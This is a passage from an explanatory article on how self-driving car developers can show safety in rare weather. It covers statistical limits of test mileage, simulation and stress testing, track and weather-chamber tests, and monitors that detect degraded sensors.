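A winter campaign still depends on luck. Waymo arrived in Denver in September 2025 but saw little winter weather, because the city had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century, Westword reported. A company spokesperson replied that what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet, including what it learns in routine Minneapolis snowstorms. That is a reasonable answer for routine snow, which probably differs little between the two cities, but it is less reassuring for freezing rain. If freezing rain fell on just one of the 30 days in the example above, the 20 cars would cover 2,000 miles in it. Ordinary service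 would take 200 million miles to provide the same amount, but the 2,000 test miles would all come from one storm.

"Snow" also covers a wide range of difficulty. PhillyVoice describes a Waymo video in which a car drives down a freshly ploughed, lightly dusted street in Philadelphia, while cars in New York, Denver and Detroit face tougher conditions. An outsider would need the miles driven and the number of failures in each of these conditions to apply the rule of three, and a list of test cities doesn't include those figures.

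Failures are hard to count because test cars usually carry a safety driver who takes over before a crash. Engineers then have to judge what the car would have done by itself. Zhao and colleagues consider a falling number of takeovers useful for planning but not as a basis for safety claims.

### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three uses only the miles driven. Engineers also have other reasons for confidence before a car goes on the road, such as tests of its emergency systems. Bayesian inference can combine that earlier confidence with the driving record, but it normally requires a probability for every possible crash rate, and engineers can rarely justify that much detail.

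Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The engineers state, for example, that they are 90% confident the car meets a certain goal. The method then arranges the other 10% in whatever way is least favourable to the car. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the goal ε is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, θ is the confidence before road testing that the car achieves it, and p is the human rate, which the car has to beat. In the worst case, all the remaining doubt lies just above p, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to expose by driving. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car's rate is no higher than p is at least

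θ·exp(−εn) / [θ·exp(−εn) + (1 − θ)·exp(−pn)]

If θ is 0.9, this reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. It takes 476 million miles if θ is 0.1.

For the 2,000 miles of freezing rain, the limit would tighten from one crash per 667 miles to about one per 2,700 if the engineers were already 90% confident that the car met a much stricter goal. That still falls short of the one crash per 5,260 miles assumed for human drivers. The engineers would also need to be 90% confident about freezing rain in particular, not just the car's general quality, since the San Antonio flood exposed a flaw in a fleet with a very good average.

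### When the miles come from a few storms

Both calculations treat the 2,000 miles as 2,000 separate tests. Suppose they all come from four storms, and that the software either handles a whole storm or fails in it. Then the fleet has passed only four tests. Software that fails in half of all such storms has a 6% chance of passing four in a row, so four passes would not rule out such software at the usual 5% threshold. Real driving falls somewhere between these extremes.

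Salako and Zhao extend the conservative method to cover this problem. They model the software with one probability of failing in general and another of failing again immediately after a failure. If the second is higher, failures cluster. An assessor who does not know whether failures cluster can instead state how strongly they doubt that the tests are independent.

In some of their scenarios, a system that never fails in testing earns less confidence than one that fails a few times. A plausible reason is that when failures cluster, a perfect record may only mean that the car never entered the conditions in which it fails, while a few scattered failures are evidence against clustering. They also found that an assessor who begins with too little confidence should not bother with road testing, since even a good record will eventually lower that confidence. For rare weather, this is an argument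 for gathering other evidence before sending cars out to test on icy roads.

### Old miles after an update

Driving records lose some of their value when the software changes. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much for a version that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to provide evidence that it matches human drivers. If the engineers are certain that the next version is no worse, all the old miles count for it. If they are 99% sure, the new version has to drive about 19 million miles without a death. If they are 80% sure, it has to drive about 170 million.

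Surprisingly, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch, because the starting assumptions differ. The assessment of the old version began with 90% confidence that it met a very strict goal, but the engineers claim to be only 80% sure that the new one is no worse than the old. More driving with the old version cannot remove the remaining 20% doubt. Past a certain point it even makes matters worse, because the better the old version proves to be, the more easily the new one can fall short of it.

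The same calculation applies when the company takes unchanged software to another city. Engineers would have little basis for claiming 99% confidence that a car with a good record in Phoenix will be as safe in Minneapolis in January.

Confidence that the cars can handle rare weather is also hard to justify after an update, because retraining may make a network worse in snow without noticeably changing its average record. If an update in June replaces the version that drove through the previous winter, the new version won't have driven in real snow when the next winter begins, unless the company tests it in the southern hemisphere.

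Koopman (2025), a specialist in self-driving safety for about 30 years, is more pessimistic. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, he warns that every software update, perhaps weekly, and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Many updates presumably leave most of a car's behaviour unchanged, so discarding the whole record each time would be wasteful. But a company that wants to count last winter's driving as evidence has to show that updates since then have not changed how the car drives in snow.

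### Weather that no car has met

Engineers cannot count miles in a condition that nobody has thought to list. They can, however, estimate how often the fleet will meet something new. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ N₁/N

where N is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. To see why it works, imagine taking one observation out of the record at random and checking whether the rest contains another of its type. It won't if the type appeared only once, which happens with a chance of N₁/N. The next observation should have about the same chance of being new, as long as it comes from the same mix of conditions.

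Suppose a company's records cover 1,000,000 vehicle-hours and contain 40 types of condition that appeared in only one hour each. The chance of meeting a new type is then 40 in a million per hour. A fleet of 3,750 cars, each driving 16 hours a day, drives 60,000 hours a day and should meet about 2.4 new types a day. Most of them will be harmless. The number depends on how finely the engineers divide the weather, since they could count "snow" as one type or split it into thousands, such as "wet snow on tram rails at dusk".

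Storms violate the assumption that the hours are independent, because many cars drive through the same storm. Suppose the million hours include 20 storms, and five of them were each the only storm of their kind. If 200 cars drove through each of those five for an hour, each kind appears in the records 200 times. None of the five kinds counts as a type seen once, so these storms don't raise the estimate, which remains 2.4 a day.

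The engineers can also count storms instead of hours. Of the 20 storms, 5 were the only one of their kind, so the next storm has about a 25% chance of being a new kind. With only 20 storms, that estimate is very rough. It is still more useful than the estimate based on hours for judging the risk of a fleet-wide failure, because a new kind of storm can put hundreds of cars into the same unfamiliar conditions within an hour.

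The estimate also depends on the season. A fleet of this size drives a million hours in 17 days. If those days are in July, the estimate does not apply to January.

### The heavy tail

Finding new conditions helps only if there are few enough of them to fix. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. In the first world there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, engineers will have seen every kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. In the second world there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, so engineers will see only 1% of them in the same billion miles. Fixing those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

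In the second world, surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that each is extremely rare but there are so many that together they account for most of the risk. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by test driving and fixing each failure. Cars would also need a way to detect when they meet a surprise.

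Koopman's slides rightly put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", because the example does not show which world is the real one. The Good–Turing estimate could help distinguish them, since it uses the number of types of surprise seen exactly once to estimate the chance of meeting a new type. After a billion miles in the first world, almost no type would have appeared exactly once. In the second, about 990 would have, which gives a chance of one new surprise per 1.01 million miles, the same as Koopman's figure. A company could check its own records for this pattern, but many cars may meet a new type in the same storm, and the count would then miss it.

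One reply is that surprises come in groups. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, argues that the tail of rare situations is huge but "enumerable". Mobileye's in-house tool, Meteor, proposes a general description of a failure, searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes, and checks whether the model fails on those too. If it does, engineers train the model on the whole group.

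How much test driving helps depends on how many other surprises each repair also fixes. Suppose Koopman's 100,000 surprises fall into 1,000 groups of 100, and fixing one member of a group fixes the rest. Each group then occurs about once in a billion miles, so a billion miles of testing would reveal 63% of the groups. After repairs, the average distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles. That is far better than the 1.01 million miles expected if each repair fixed only one surprise, but it would not solve the problem.

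Mobileye sells driving systems, and the article describes its method without reporting how much safer the method made a car. Meteor also starts from failures on data the company already has. It can generate versions of a scene in rain or snow, but a person or program first has to identify the kind of ice that matters.

Mobileye agrees with Koopman on the value of simply driving more. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) analyse a small network that learns common and rare cases together. Common situations often have several acceptable answers, so they keep adding noise to the training, and the network has to learn the rare cases despite that noise. Learning a case that is ten times rarer takes this network about a hundred times as much training data in total. Real driving models are much more complicated, so the exact ratio may not apply to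 them.

Another reply is that better software needs fewer examples. That may reduce the driving a car needs to learn, but not the driving needed to show that it handles rare weather, because the rule of three applies however the car learned. One safe crossing of an icy bridge is still only one trial. An expert named Olson told Tech Brew (2026) that learning to drive by rote takes hundreds of millions of miles, while a system that can reason about how the world works needs "a lot less data". This is plausible, since people manage to drive in weather they have never seen, usually by slowing down.

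Koopman's argument does not depend on an endless tail, because 100,000 kinds of surprise are already too many to find in a billion miles. A comment on *What's hard about long tails*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that real tails end somewhere, since an insurer cannot lose more than the value of everything it insures.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether engineers can catch enough edge cases, rather than all of them, for the remaining risk to be acceptable. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Meanwhile, he argues, companies rely on remote staff to help with the rest, which works only when the car detects that it needs help.

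## Can simulation and track tests find the gap before release?

Simulation and track tests can find many weather gaps before release, but passing them does not show that no gaps remain. Their main advantage over test driving is that engineers do not have to wait for the weather. A company that would need years to drive 2,000 miles in freezing rain can simulate those miles in days, and it can test every new software version in the same storm. One simulated failure can also reveal a flaw that a fleet of four hundred taxis would otherwise share.

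However, the storm should vary somewhat between tests. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warn that repeated testing on a small fixed set of cases often produces software that handles those cases but few others. A simulated storm also contains only what its makers put into it. If the simulator gives ice the grip of wet tarmac, a taxi that mistakes ice for wet tarmac will cross the simulated bridge safely every time.

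### Changing the weather in a recorded scene

In the simplest method, engineers run the driving software on a recorded scene, then change only the weather in the images, run the software again and compare the two decisions. If the car steered left around a parked van in sunshine, it should steer left around the same van in drizzle.

Engineers call this metamorphic testing. It is useful because nobody has to write down the correct output for every scene, a difficulty that *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) gives as the reason for the method. Engineers only need to state a relation that should hold between the two outputs, such as

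|s(rain) − s(clear)| ≤ ε  and  v(rain) ≤ v(clear)

where s is the steering angle, v is the speed, and ε is a small tolerance. In words, rain should hardly change the steering on a given road and should never make the car go faster. UniAD, the research system that generally drove faster in simulated rain, would have broken the second relation.

*AutoMT* (2025) takes its relations from traffic rules, with changes such as rain, snow and nightfall. Three specialists in metamorphic testing rated whether each relation matched its rule, but a relation can match its rule and still be too weak. A taxi that drives at 40 miles per hour on a dry bridge and 38 on an icy one satisfies a relation that requires it to slow down on ice, although it would have to slow to about 15 to stop in the same distance. Comparing the two versions of a scene also misses any mistake the software makes in both.

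Changing only the weather in a driving image is hard. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion XL at a setting that alters each picture only slightly. This helps preserve the road layout but presumably limits how severe the weather can look. *GSRAIN* compared several ways of adding rain to driving images. One of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, changed parts of the scene despite a prompt to preserve the content strictly. In one set of three camera views, it added an umbrella above a pedestrian in the left view only. If the driving software brakes differently after such an edit, engineers cannot tell whether it reacted to the rain or to the umbrella.

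### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random variations waste most of their runs on scenes that the software handles easily. Adaptive stress testing looks for trouble deliberately. A simulator runs the software under test while a second program adds a disturbance at each moment, for example by removing points from a lidar scan. The second program learns by trial and error, and its reward for a whole run is

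reward = Σ log p(a) − α, with α subtracted only if nothing fails

Here a is the disturbance at each moment, p(a) is its probability, and α is a large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program's reward is highest when it finds the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. A failure that takes three one-in-ten disturbances has a probability of one in a thousand, so it earns a higher reward than a failure that takes a single one-in-a-million disturbance.

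In 2022, Delecki and colleagues applied this search to simulated rain. They took 123 clear-weather scenes from a real driving dataset and added rain of 5 to 15 millimetres per hour to the lidar data. A run counted as a failure if the software lost track of a vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or predicted a final position more than 15 metres off. The search found a failure in 31.7% of the scenes, compared with 22.1% for random rain with the same number of attempts. In rain of 20 to 40 millimetres per hour, it found failures in 51.2% of scenes, compared with 25.1% for random rain.

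In one scene, a car beside the test vehicle accelerated straight ahead, but in the simulated rain it seemed to be turning into the test vehicle's lane. That error might make a self-driving car brake hard in traffic for no reason, but the experiment didn't test braking because it ran only tracking and prediction on recordings, without a planner. The percentages give the share of scenes in which an intensive search for failures found at least one, not the failure rate in rain.

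Academic driving software is fairly easy to break, so it was unclear whether such searches would work on a company's planner. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tried two of them on a commercial planner for self-driving lorries. Torc Robotics, which develops such lorries, helped fund the work, and three of its employees are co-authors. In the main scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the lorry on a highway while the planner receives a slightly wrong position for that vehicle.

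Ordinary random simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. By the rule of three, the planner could still crash in up to one run in 667. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

The other search, diffusion-based failure sampling, begins with random sequences of position errors. It keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model to produce similar sequences, and repeats the process with the new ones. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs, a much lower rate than adaptive stress testing's 94.6%, but its position errors were far more probable under the assumed noise. Its failures were also more varied, whereas adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern. Avoiding four of the nine collisions would have required harder braking than the lorry was capable of, and Warner and colleagues blame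 the planner for the other five. Finding each collision cost about 52 cents of computing, so cost is no obstacle to using the method before every release.

The errors that Warner and colleagues injected shift the apparent position of one vehicle by a random amount and do not represent weather. The typical error along the road is 1 + 0.02x metres, where x is the distance to the vehicle in metres, so it is 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. Warner and colleagues chose this formula as a limit that a lorry's sensors should meet, and they argue that a lorry whose sensors meet it should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

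In fog, the sensors may fall outside the limit. Fog can also hide a vehicle completely, spray can make the sensors detect a vehicle that isn't there, and ice lengthens the braking distance without changing where anyone appears to be. The test included none of these effects. The result is still a warning about weather testing, because 2,000 random runs found no failures, even though a search could find them in 300.

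### Estimating how often a failure happens

A search shows that a failure is possible, but a company also needs to know how common it is. Importance sampling provides an estimate. Engineers simulate a rare condition far more often than it occurs and then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ [p(x)/q(x)], summed over the runs that fail

N is the number of runs, p(x) is the real probability of scenario x, and q(x) is the probability with which engineers simulated it.

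Suppose a taxi meets an icy bridge on one trip in 100,000 and crashes on 2% of those trips. Engineers simulate 100,000 trips with ice at its natural frequency, then another 100,000 with ice 1,000 times as frequent.

| | Natural frequency | Ice 1,000 times too often |
|---|---|---|
| Icy trips expected | 1 | 1,000 |
| Crashes on ice expected | 0.02 | 20 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| Weighted crashes per 100,000 trips | 0.02 | 0.02 |

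Both columns have the same average, but the first would nearly always produce no crash at all, and the engineers would learn nothing. The second gives them about 20 crashes to study and an estimate that is typically within about 22% of the right answer. At the natural frequency, they would need 100 million simulated trips to see as many. (Trips without ice get a weight of about 1.01, since the engineers simulated slightly too few of them.)

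The weight of 1/1,000 is correct only if ice occurs on one trip in 100,000. If it occurs on one in 10,000, the weight should be 1/100 and the true rate is ten times the estimate. Running more simulations would not reveal the mistake and would only make the engineers more certain of the wrong number. Once they have better weather records, they can correct the estimate by changing the weight, without new runs. They can do the same for a city with more ice.

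A fleet operator needs to know the crash rate within a storm, even if the average is correct, because 1,000 icy crossings in one morning would cause about 20 crashes. The engineers have to calculate that rate anyway.

Norden and colleagues used a more elaborate version in 2019 to test OpenPilot, driver-assistance software from the company Comma AI. They varied the weather and the behaviour of five other vehicles on a simulated highway. Since they did not know which combinations were dangerous, they ran a batch of random scenarios, discarded the safest, made slightly altered copies of the rest, and repeated the process with stricter thresholds of danger. The probability of a failure is the product of the shares that remain at each step. If one scenario in ten remains at each of four steps, the probability is (1/10)⁴, or one in 10,000.

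The failure rate in simulation was roughly one in 10,000 runs, with failure defined as coming within a tenth of a second of a collision. Each run covered about 200 metres, so this amounts to one failure per 1,250 miles or so. With a generative model trained on the failures, the method needed about a hundredth as many runs as random simulation for the same precision. For events more common than one in a thousand, however, random simulation was more efficient than the basic method.

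The figure of 1,250 miles is a poor guide to OpenPilot's performance on real roads. The simulator had no radar, although most cars with OpenPilot did, and Norden and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong assumption about traffic or weather would bias the result. Their findings about the causes are more useful. The failures fell into groups that involved either rain or direct sun, at low or high relative speed. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner made poor use of that warning and accelerated into the car, relying on a position estimate that had shifted well forward. Neither module failed badly by itself, so separate tests of perception and planning would probably have missed the problem.

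### A whole system in simulated rain

Recent tools for testing complete driving systems mostly vary the traffic. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for near misses in simulations that ended safely. It extracts the seconds around each near miss, swaps the other vehicle for a different model or alters its steering, and runs the clip again. This exposed more than twice as many failures as choosing moments at random. The tool does not change the weather, but engineers could in principle add fog to the clip instead.

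In *GSRAIN*'s closed-loop test, simulated rain turned a near miss by the driving model UniAD into a collision, which suggests that simulation can find the gap before release. *GSRAIN* builds its scenes from real recordings and adds drops whose size, speed and number match measured rainfall. At 8.5 millimetres of rain per hour, each cubic metre of air contains 1,190 drops. Drops within about 3 metres of the camera appear as streaks, and those farther away blur into haze.

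The driving test had only eight runs, enough to reveal a failure but too few to establish how often it happens. It also used a research model, not a commercial robotaxi. A planner like the one Warner and colleagues tested could be much harder to disrupt, or its failures could just be harder to find.

### Real water on tracks and in chambers

A test track or weather chamber exposes real sensors to real water, so engineers don't have to program the effect of droplets landing on the lens cover. They set the intensity of the sprinklers or fog machines, place a target such as a car or a dummy pedestrian at a known distance, and record what the sensors return as the test vehicle approaches. They repeat the run in clear air and at other intensities.

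The rain at a test facility may not match the setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from two European facilities, CARISSMA and PAVIN. A setting of 50 millimetres per hour produced about 31 at CARISSMA and 39 at PAVIN. An engineer who relied on the settings would overstate how much rain the car had handled, and by a different amount at each site.

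The artificial rain is also uneven. Xia and colleagues measured it at 45 points in a shower 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. Two of the best paths through it corresponded to natural rain of 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres per hour. They recommend describing a test by the rain along the sensor's path, including the sizes and speeds of the drops, instead of by the rain machine's setting. The shower's short length also limits its use as a driving test, because a car at 40 miles per hour crosses it in 0.4 seconds.

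Uneven artificial rain may explain some odd results. In one chamber experiment that Xia and colleagues describe, the number of lidar points on a target fell as the rain increased, then partly recovered at 120 millimetres per hour. The researchers attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and the spray pattern. Without that detail, the result could be misread as evidence that lidar works better in heavier rain.

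These facilities mainly test what the sensors detect. A test for the flooded-road defect would need a basin of known depth and enough room for the car to approach at 40 miles per hour. Three depths, three speeds, and day and night would make 18 combinations, few enough to repeat for each major release. But the basin would be a poor imitation of an overflowing creek, because its water is still, its edges are familiar and no traffic is approaching from behind. Track tests are therefore best for checking how cars handle hazards that engineers have already identified, and whether a simulator reproduces those hazards correctly.

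### Waymo's flooded cul-de-sac

In February 2026, Waymo presented a world model based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D scenes. Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a huge and varied collection of videos, so it can depict events that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data like that from its own sensors, alongside the camera images.

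Engineers can control a scene by changing how the simulated car drives, by rearranging the road, signals and other road users, or by describing what they want in words. A written instruction can turn a sunny recording into a foggy or snowy one, or create an entirely new scene. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because it starts with real footage.

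The published examples include a tornado, light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, and a suburban cul-de-sac "completely submerged in stagnant flood water with floating furniture". About ten weeks later, a Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio.

Waymo published the flood scene to show what its world model could generate, and reported no result for its driving software in it. That is not enough to conclude that Waymo tested the software on floods and missed the flaw, or that the world model failed. The company may have run the software in the scene many times or not at all. Any result would depend on whether the simulated water behaved like real water and whether the test required the car to stop.

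The two floods also differed. The simulated water stood still in a residential cul-de-sac, whereas the real water in San Antonio covered a road with a 40 mph limit and carried the car away. The defect behind the recall concerned higher-speed roads, so the same software might have stopped correctly in the cul-de-sac and still driven into the San Antonio flood.

The lidar data in such a scene need particular checking, because a real scan of still water can contain gaps or phantom points. A model can learn from videos what a flood looks like, but videos contain no lidar measurements. The model has to learn those from Waymo's own recordings, which may include few floods, or extrapolate from other surfaces. It might do this well, and Waymo could find out by comparing generated scans with real ones from a flooded test basin.

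### Somebody has to ask for ice

All these methods depend on people to include the right condition. Adaptive stress testing can choose only from the disturbances its designers provide. Delecki and colleagues used rain on the lidar, and Warner and colleagues used position errors. In importance sampling, if the assumed distribution gives clear ice a probability of zero, no run will include an icy bridge, and nothing in the estimate will show the omission.

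World models make it much easier to specify a test condition, because an engineer can type a sentence instead of building a scene by hand. They may also help engineers think of new conditions by running random combinations of weather, roads and times of day generated by a program. Weather-service archives and crash reports can also suggest conditions. These approaches should catch many hazards that somebody has described before. They are less likely to catch a hazard that affects only machines, such as a kind of wet snow that people barely notice but that clings to a radar cover.

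### How close simulated weather is to real weather

If a simulator's weather is too mild, the software can pass and then fail on the road. If the weather is unrealistically harsh, engineers can spend time fixing failures that would never occur. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some failures from simulation do not recur on a physical vehicle, and that different simulators can produce different test results for the same driver-assistance system.

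One review covered 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in all kinds of conditions, not only weather. Three of the studies used a weather chamber. Of the 235, 179 tried to narrow the gap. The studies measured sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics or safety outcomes, but only 61 measured more than one of these, and three measured all four. A typical study can therefore show that simulated images have become more realistic without showing that the car would drive the same way in reality as in simulation.

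A simulation can easily look realistic and still give the wrong verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a better image may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error may reverse the verdict when the car is close to its braking limit. UniAD was that close in clear weather, with a margin of 0.11 seconds. *GSRAIN* found that two object detectors gave similar results for cars in the original recordings and in the reconstructed scenes. This is good evidence for the reconstruction in clear weather, but *GSRAIN* did not test the rain in the same way, which would require recordings of the same junctions in a real downpour.

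Simulated weather may also affect some sensors and spare others. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset with three densities of fog, degrades the camera and lidar data but deliberately leaves the radar data unchanged. This is a reasonable approximation for fog, but in wet snow it would hide the problem of snow covering the radar. *FogDrive* recommends confirming results on real measurements before applying them to real fog.

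*S2R-Bench* (2025) compares real snow and fog with simulated versions, a comparison the field needs. To simulate fog, one method places droplets irregularly around the lidar and radar, and a separate image-editing function adds fog to the camera images. If the two do not match, fog may hide a car in the camera image where the lidar data show only thin fog. Software that combines the sensors could then do better in simulation than in real fog, which would affect both sensors in the same place.

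Developers can reasonably reply that simulated weather has become more realistic. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines the physics of rain and snow with a learned model, and reports strong agreement between its lidar data and real data on several statistical measures. Adding the simulated data to training also improved object detection. This shows the data are useful for training, but a detector can learn from data that are not accurate enough for deciding whether a car is safe to release.

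A simulator can find gaps without being perfect. Suppose a search produces 100 failures in simulated freezing rain, and 60 of them are artefacts of the simulator. Engineers who examine all 100 and reproduce the plausible ones on an icy track will find the 40 real flaws before the cars carry passengers. Norden and colleagues recommend using real-world tests to confirm what simulation has found.

The reply works less well when the simulator reports no failures, because engineers then have no failure to test on the track. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly distinguish between discovering failures, choosing between software versions, passing or failing a version, and estimating risk, each of which needs different evidence. For rare weather, I would trust a simulated failure enough to investigate it, but I would trust a simulated pass only if somebody had compared the simulator with real measurements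 of that weather.

### Deciding what the car should have done

A test also needs a definition of failure, and the usual ones would not have caught the San Antonio flaw. Warner and colleagues searched for collisions, as did Naziri and colleagues. Norden and colleagues counted collisions and extreme near misses, and *GSRAIN* measured collisions, time to collision and comfort. A car that slows smoothly and drives into a flooded lane with no other vehicle nearby would pass all these measures. Its simulated wheels might even keep their grip if the simulator models the water only as a shiny surface.

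Engineers would have to add a rule about water. "Stop for any water" is easy to test, but it would stop taxis at every puddle. "Stop before water deeper than 15 centimetres" is better, but engineers can test it only if the depth is recorded. A simulator built from explicit shapes can provide that depth. A world model that generates camera and lidar data may have no definite depth beneath the water's surface, so someone would have to assign one.

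The rule also has to account for traffic behind the car. On a 40 mph road, stopping abruptly at the water's edge may cause a rear-end collision, and slowing to a crawl may take the car into the flood. The test could require the car to start braking early enough to stop gently, but the car would then have to detect the water from far away. If it can't, it should drive more slowly in heavy rain before any flood is in sight, which a test that begins at the water's edge can't check.

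## Can a vehicle tell that the weather is beyond it?

A vehicle can often detect that fog, dust or mud has obscured its sensors' view. It is much less likely to detect a danger that the sensors record clearly but the software misreads, such as clear ice on a bridge. Dangerous weather is also so rare that more than 99% of the alarms from even a fairly accurate monitor can be false.

### Three checks that can disagree

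A monitor is a program that runs alongside the driving software and watches for problems. It can check whether the sensors still see well enough for the car to drive (degradation detection), whether the input is unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection), and whether the weather is outside the car's operating limits. A car can pass one of these checks and fail another.

| Situation | Can the sensors see well enough? | Is the input like the training data? | Is the weather within the operating limits? |
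|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog, for software trained on plenty of fog | No | Yes | No, if the limits exclude dense fog |
| Fresh snow under a blue sky, for software trained without snow | Yes | No | Yes, if the company has approved light snow |
| Rain slightly heavier than the approved maximum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mud on the camera on a sunny day | No | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Clear ice that looks like a wet road | Yes | Apparently | No |

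Unfamiliarity is a poor measure of danger. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, cite a survey's argument that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are unsafe. A car that stopped for everything unfamiliar would make unnecessary stops, for example when it detected a carnival float.

Clear ice is the hardest case in the table. The operating limits exclude it, but that helps only if the car can detect it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes the same problem with heavy snowfall. If the system detects heavy snow too rarely, the car can drive in weather it was not designed for without ever starting the manoeuvre that would bring it to a stop.

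### Measuring the view

Software can estimate how thick the fog is from the way contrast falls with distance. Suppose it tracks one object and records contrast C1 at distance d1 and C2 at a greater distance, d2. The extinction coefficient of the fog is then

σ = ln(C1/C2) / (d2 − d1)

If a parked van keeps 30% of its contrast at 20 metres and 9% at 40 metres, the fog's extinction coefficient σ is about 0.06 per metre, so visibility is about 50 metres. The car can then drive slowly enough to stop within that distance. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) uses paired cameras, which can measure the distances to the van. For dirt on the lens, *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) cites a method that divides the image into tiles and estimates how much of each tile the dirt covers.

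These measurements should detect fog, dust, droplets and mud, and a count of saturated pixels should detect low sun. They would miss ice and flood water, which can be on the road when visibility is excellent. They also require an object whose contrast the software can track, and it may find none on an empty road at night.

Even ordinary fog can be hard to identify from images alone. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set an object detector's confidence threshold so that it should miss at most 20% of objects. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% in fog. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept misses below 20%, but this method requires the car to identify the weather, and the camera-only weather estimators they tried did not separate fog from other conditions. They also point out that the car has no record of the objects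 it misses while driving, so it cannot measure its own miss rate on the road.

Better sensors can reduce the need for a warning. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability keeps glare from degrading its cameras' performance. This capability would not help in thick fog.

### Comparing sensors and rebuilding their data

If the radar tracks a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, one of them is wrong. Comparing sensors should catch weather that affects one much more than another, such as fog, dust or glare. It would miss wet snow that covers both sensors, and ice that affects neither. A disagreement also doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so engineers have to decide in advance which one to trust in which conditions.

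Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, combined this comparison with reconstruction error. They drove a ground robot through tunnels, with and without dense artificial smoke. For each lidar scan they recorded twelve measurements, including the number of returns, their brightness, and the gap between the lidar and radar estimates of the robot's position. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, on measurements from clear air only. Such a network rebuilds unfamiliar data less accurately, so a large error suggests that something has changed.

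The robot switched from lidar to radar when the error, averaged over the last 50 estimates, exceeded the 99th percentile of the errors in clear air. In one smoky tunnel the lidar stopped sending scans, so the autoencoder had nothing to rebuild. A separate rule then switched the robot to radar once the latest scan was more than 1.5 seconds old. The robot used lidar in clear air and radar in smoke, as intended, but Mukherjee and colleagues had no independent record of its position, so they could not measure how accurately it located itself.

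At about five scans a second, 50 estimates cover ten seconds, in which a car at 40 miles per hour travels 179 metres. A very large error would push the average over the threshold sooner, but a road vehicle would still need a quicker version.

Reconstruction error should detect weather that changes the sensor data a lot, including kinds that no engineer thought to list. It would miss ice that looks like a wet road, and it would raise false alarms in unfamiliar but harmless conditions. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested an existing monitor of this type, SelfOracle, on 100 driving plans. It flagged 3 of the 9 unsafe plans and 16 of the other 91. Picking 19 plans at random would have caught about two unsafe ones, so the monitor did little better than chance, although nine unsafe plans are too few to be sure.

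### Distance in a network's internal features

A driving network converts each image into a long list of numbers, called features, before it makes a decision. Engineers can record these features for the training data, fit a probability distribution p to them, and score each new input:

novelty = −log p(features)

The score is high when the features are far from those of the training data, so it should catch weather that produces very different features, such as the first heavy snow. It may miss ice even when visibility is good. A network that was never trained to distinguish ice from water may give both almost the same features, and then no measure of distance between the features could separate them.

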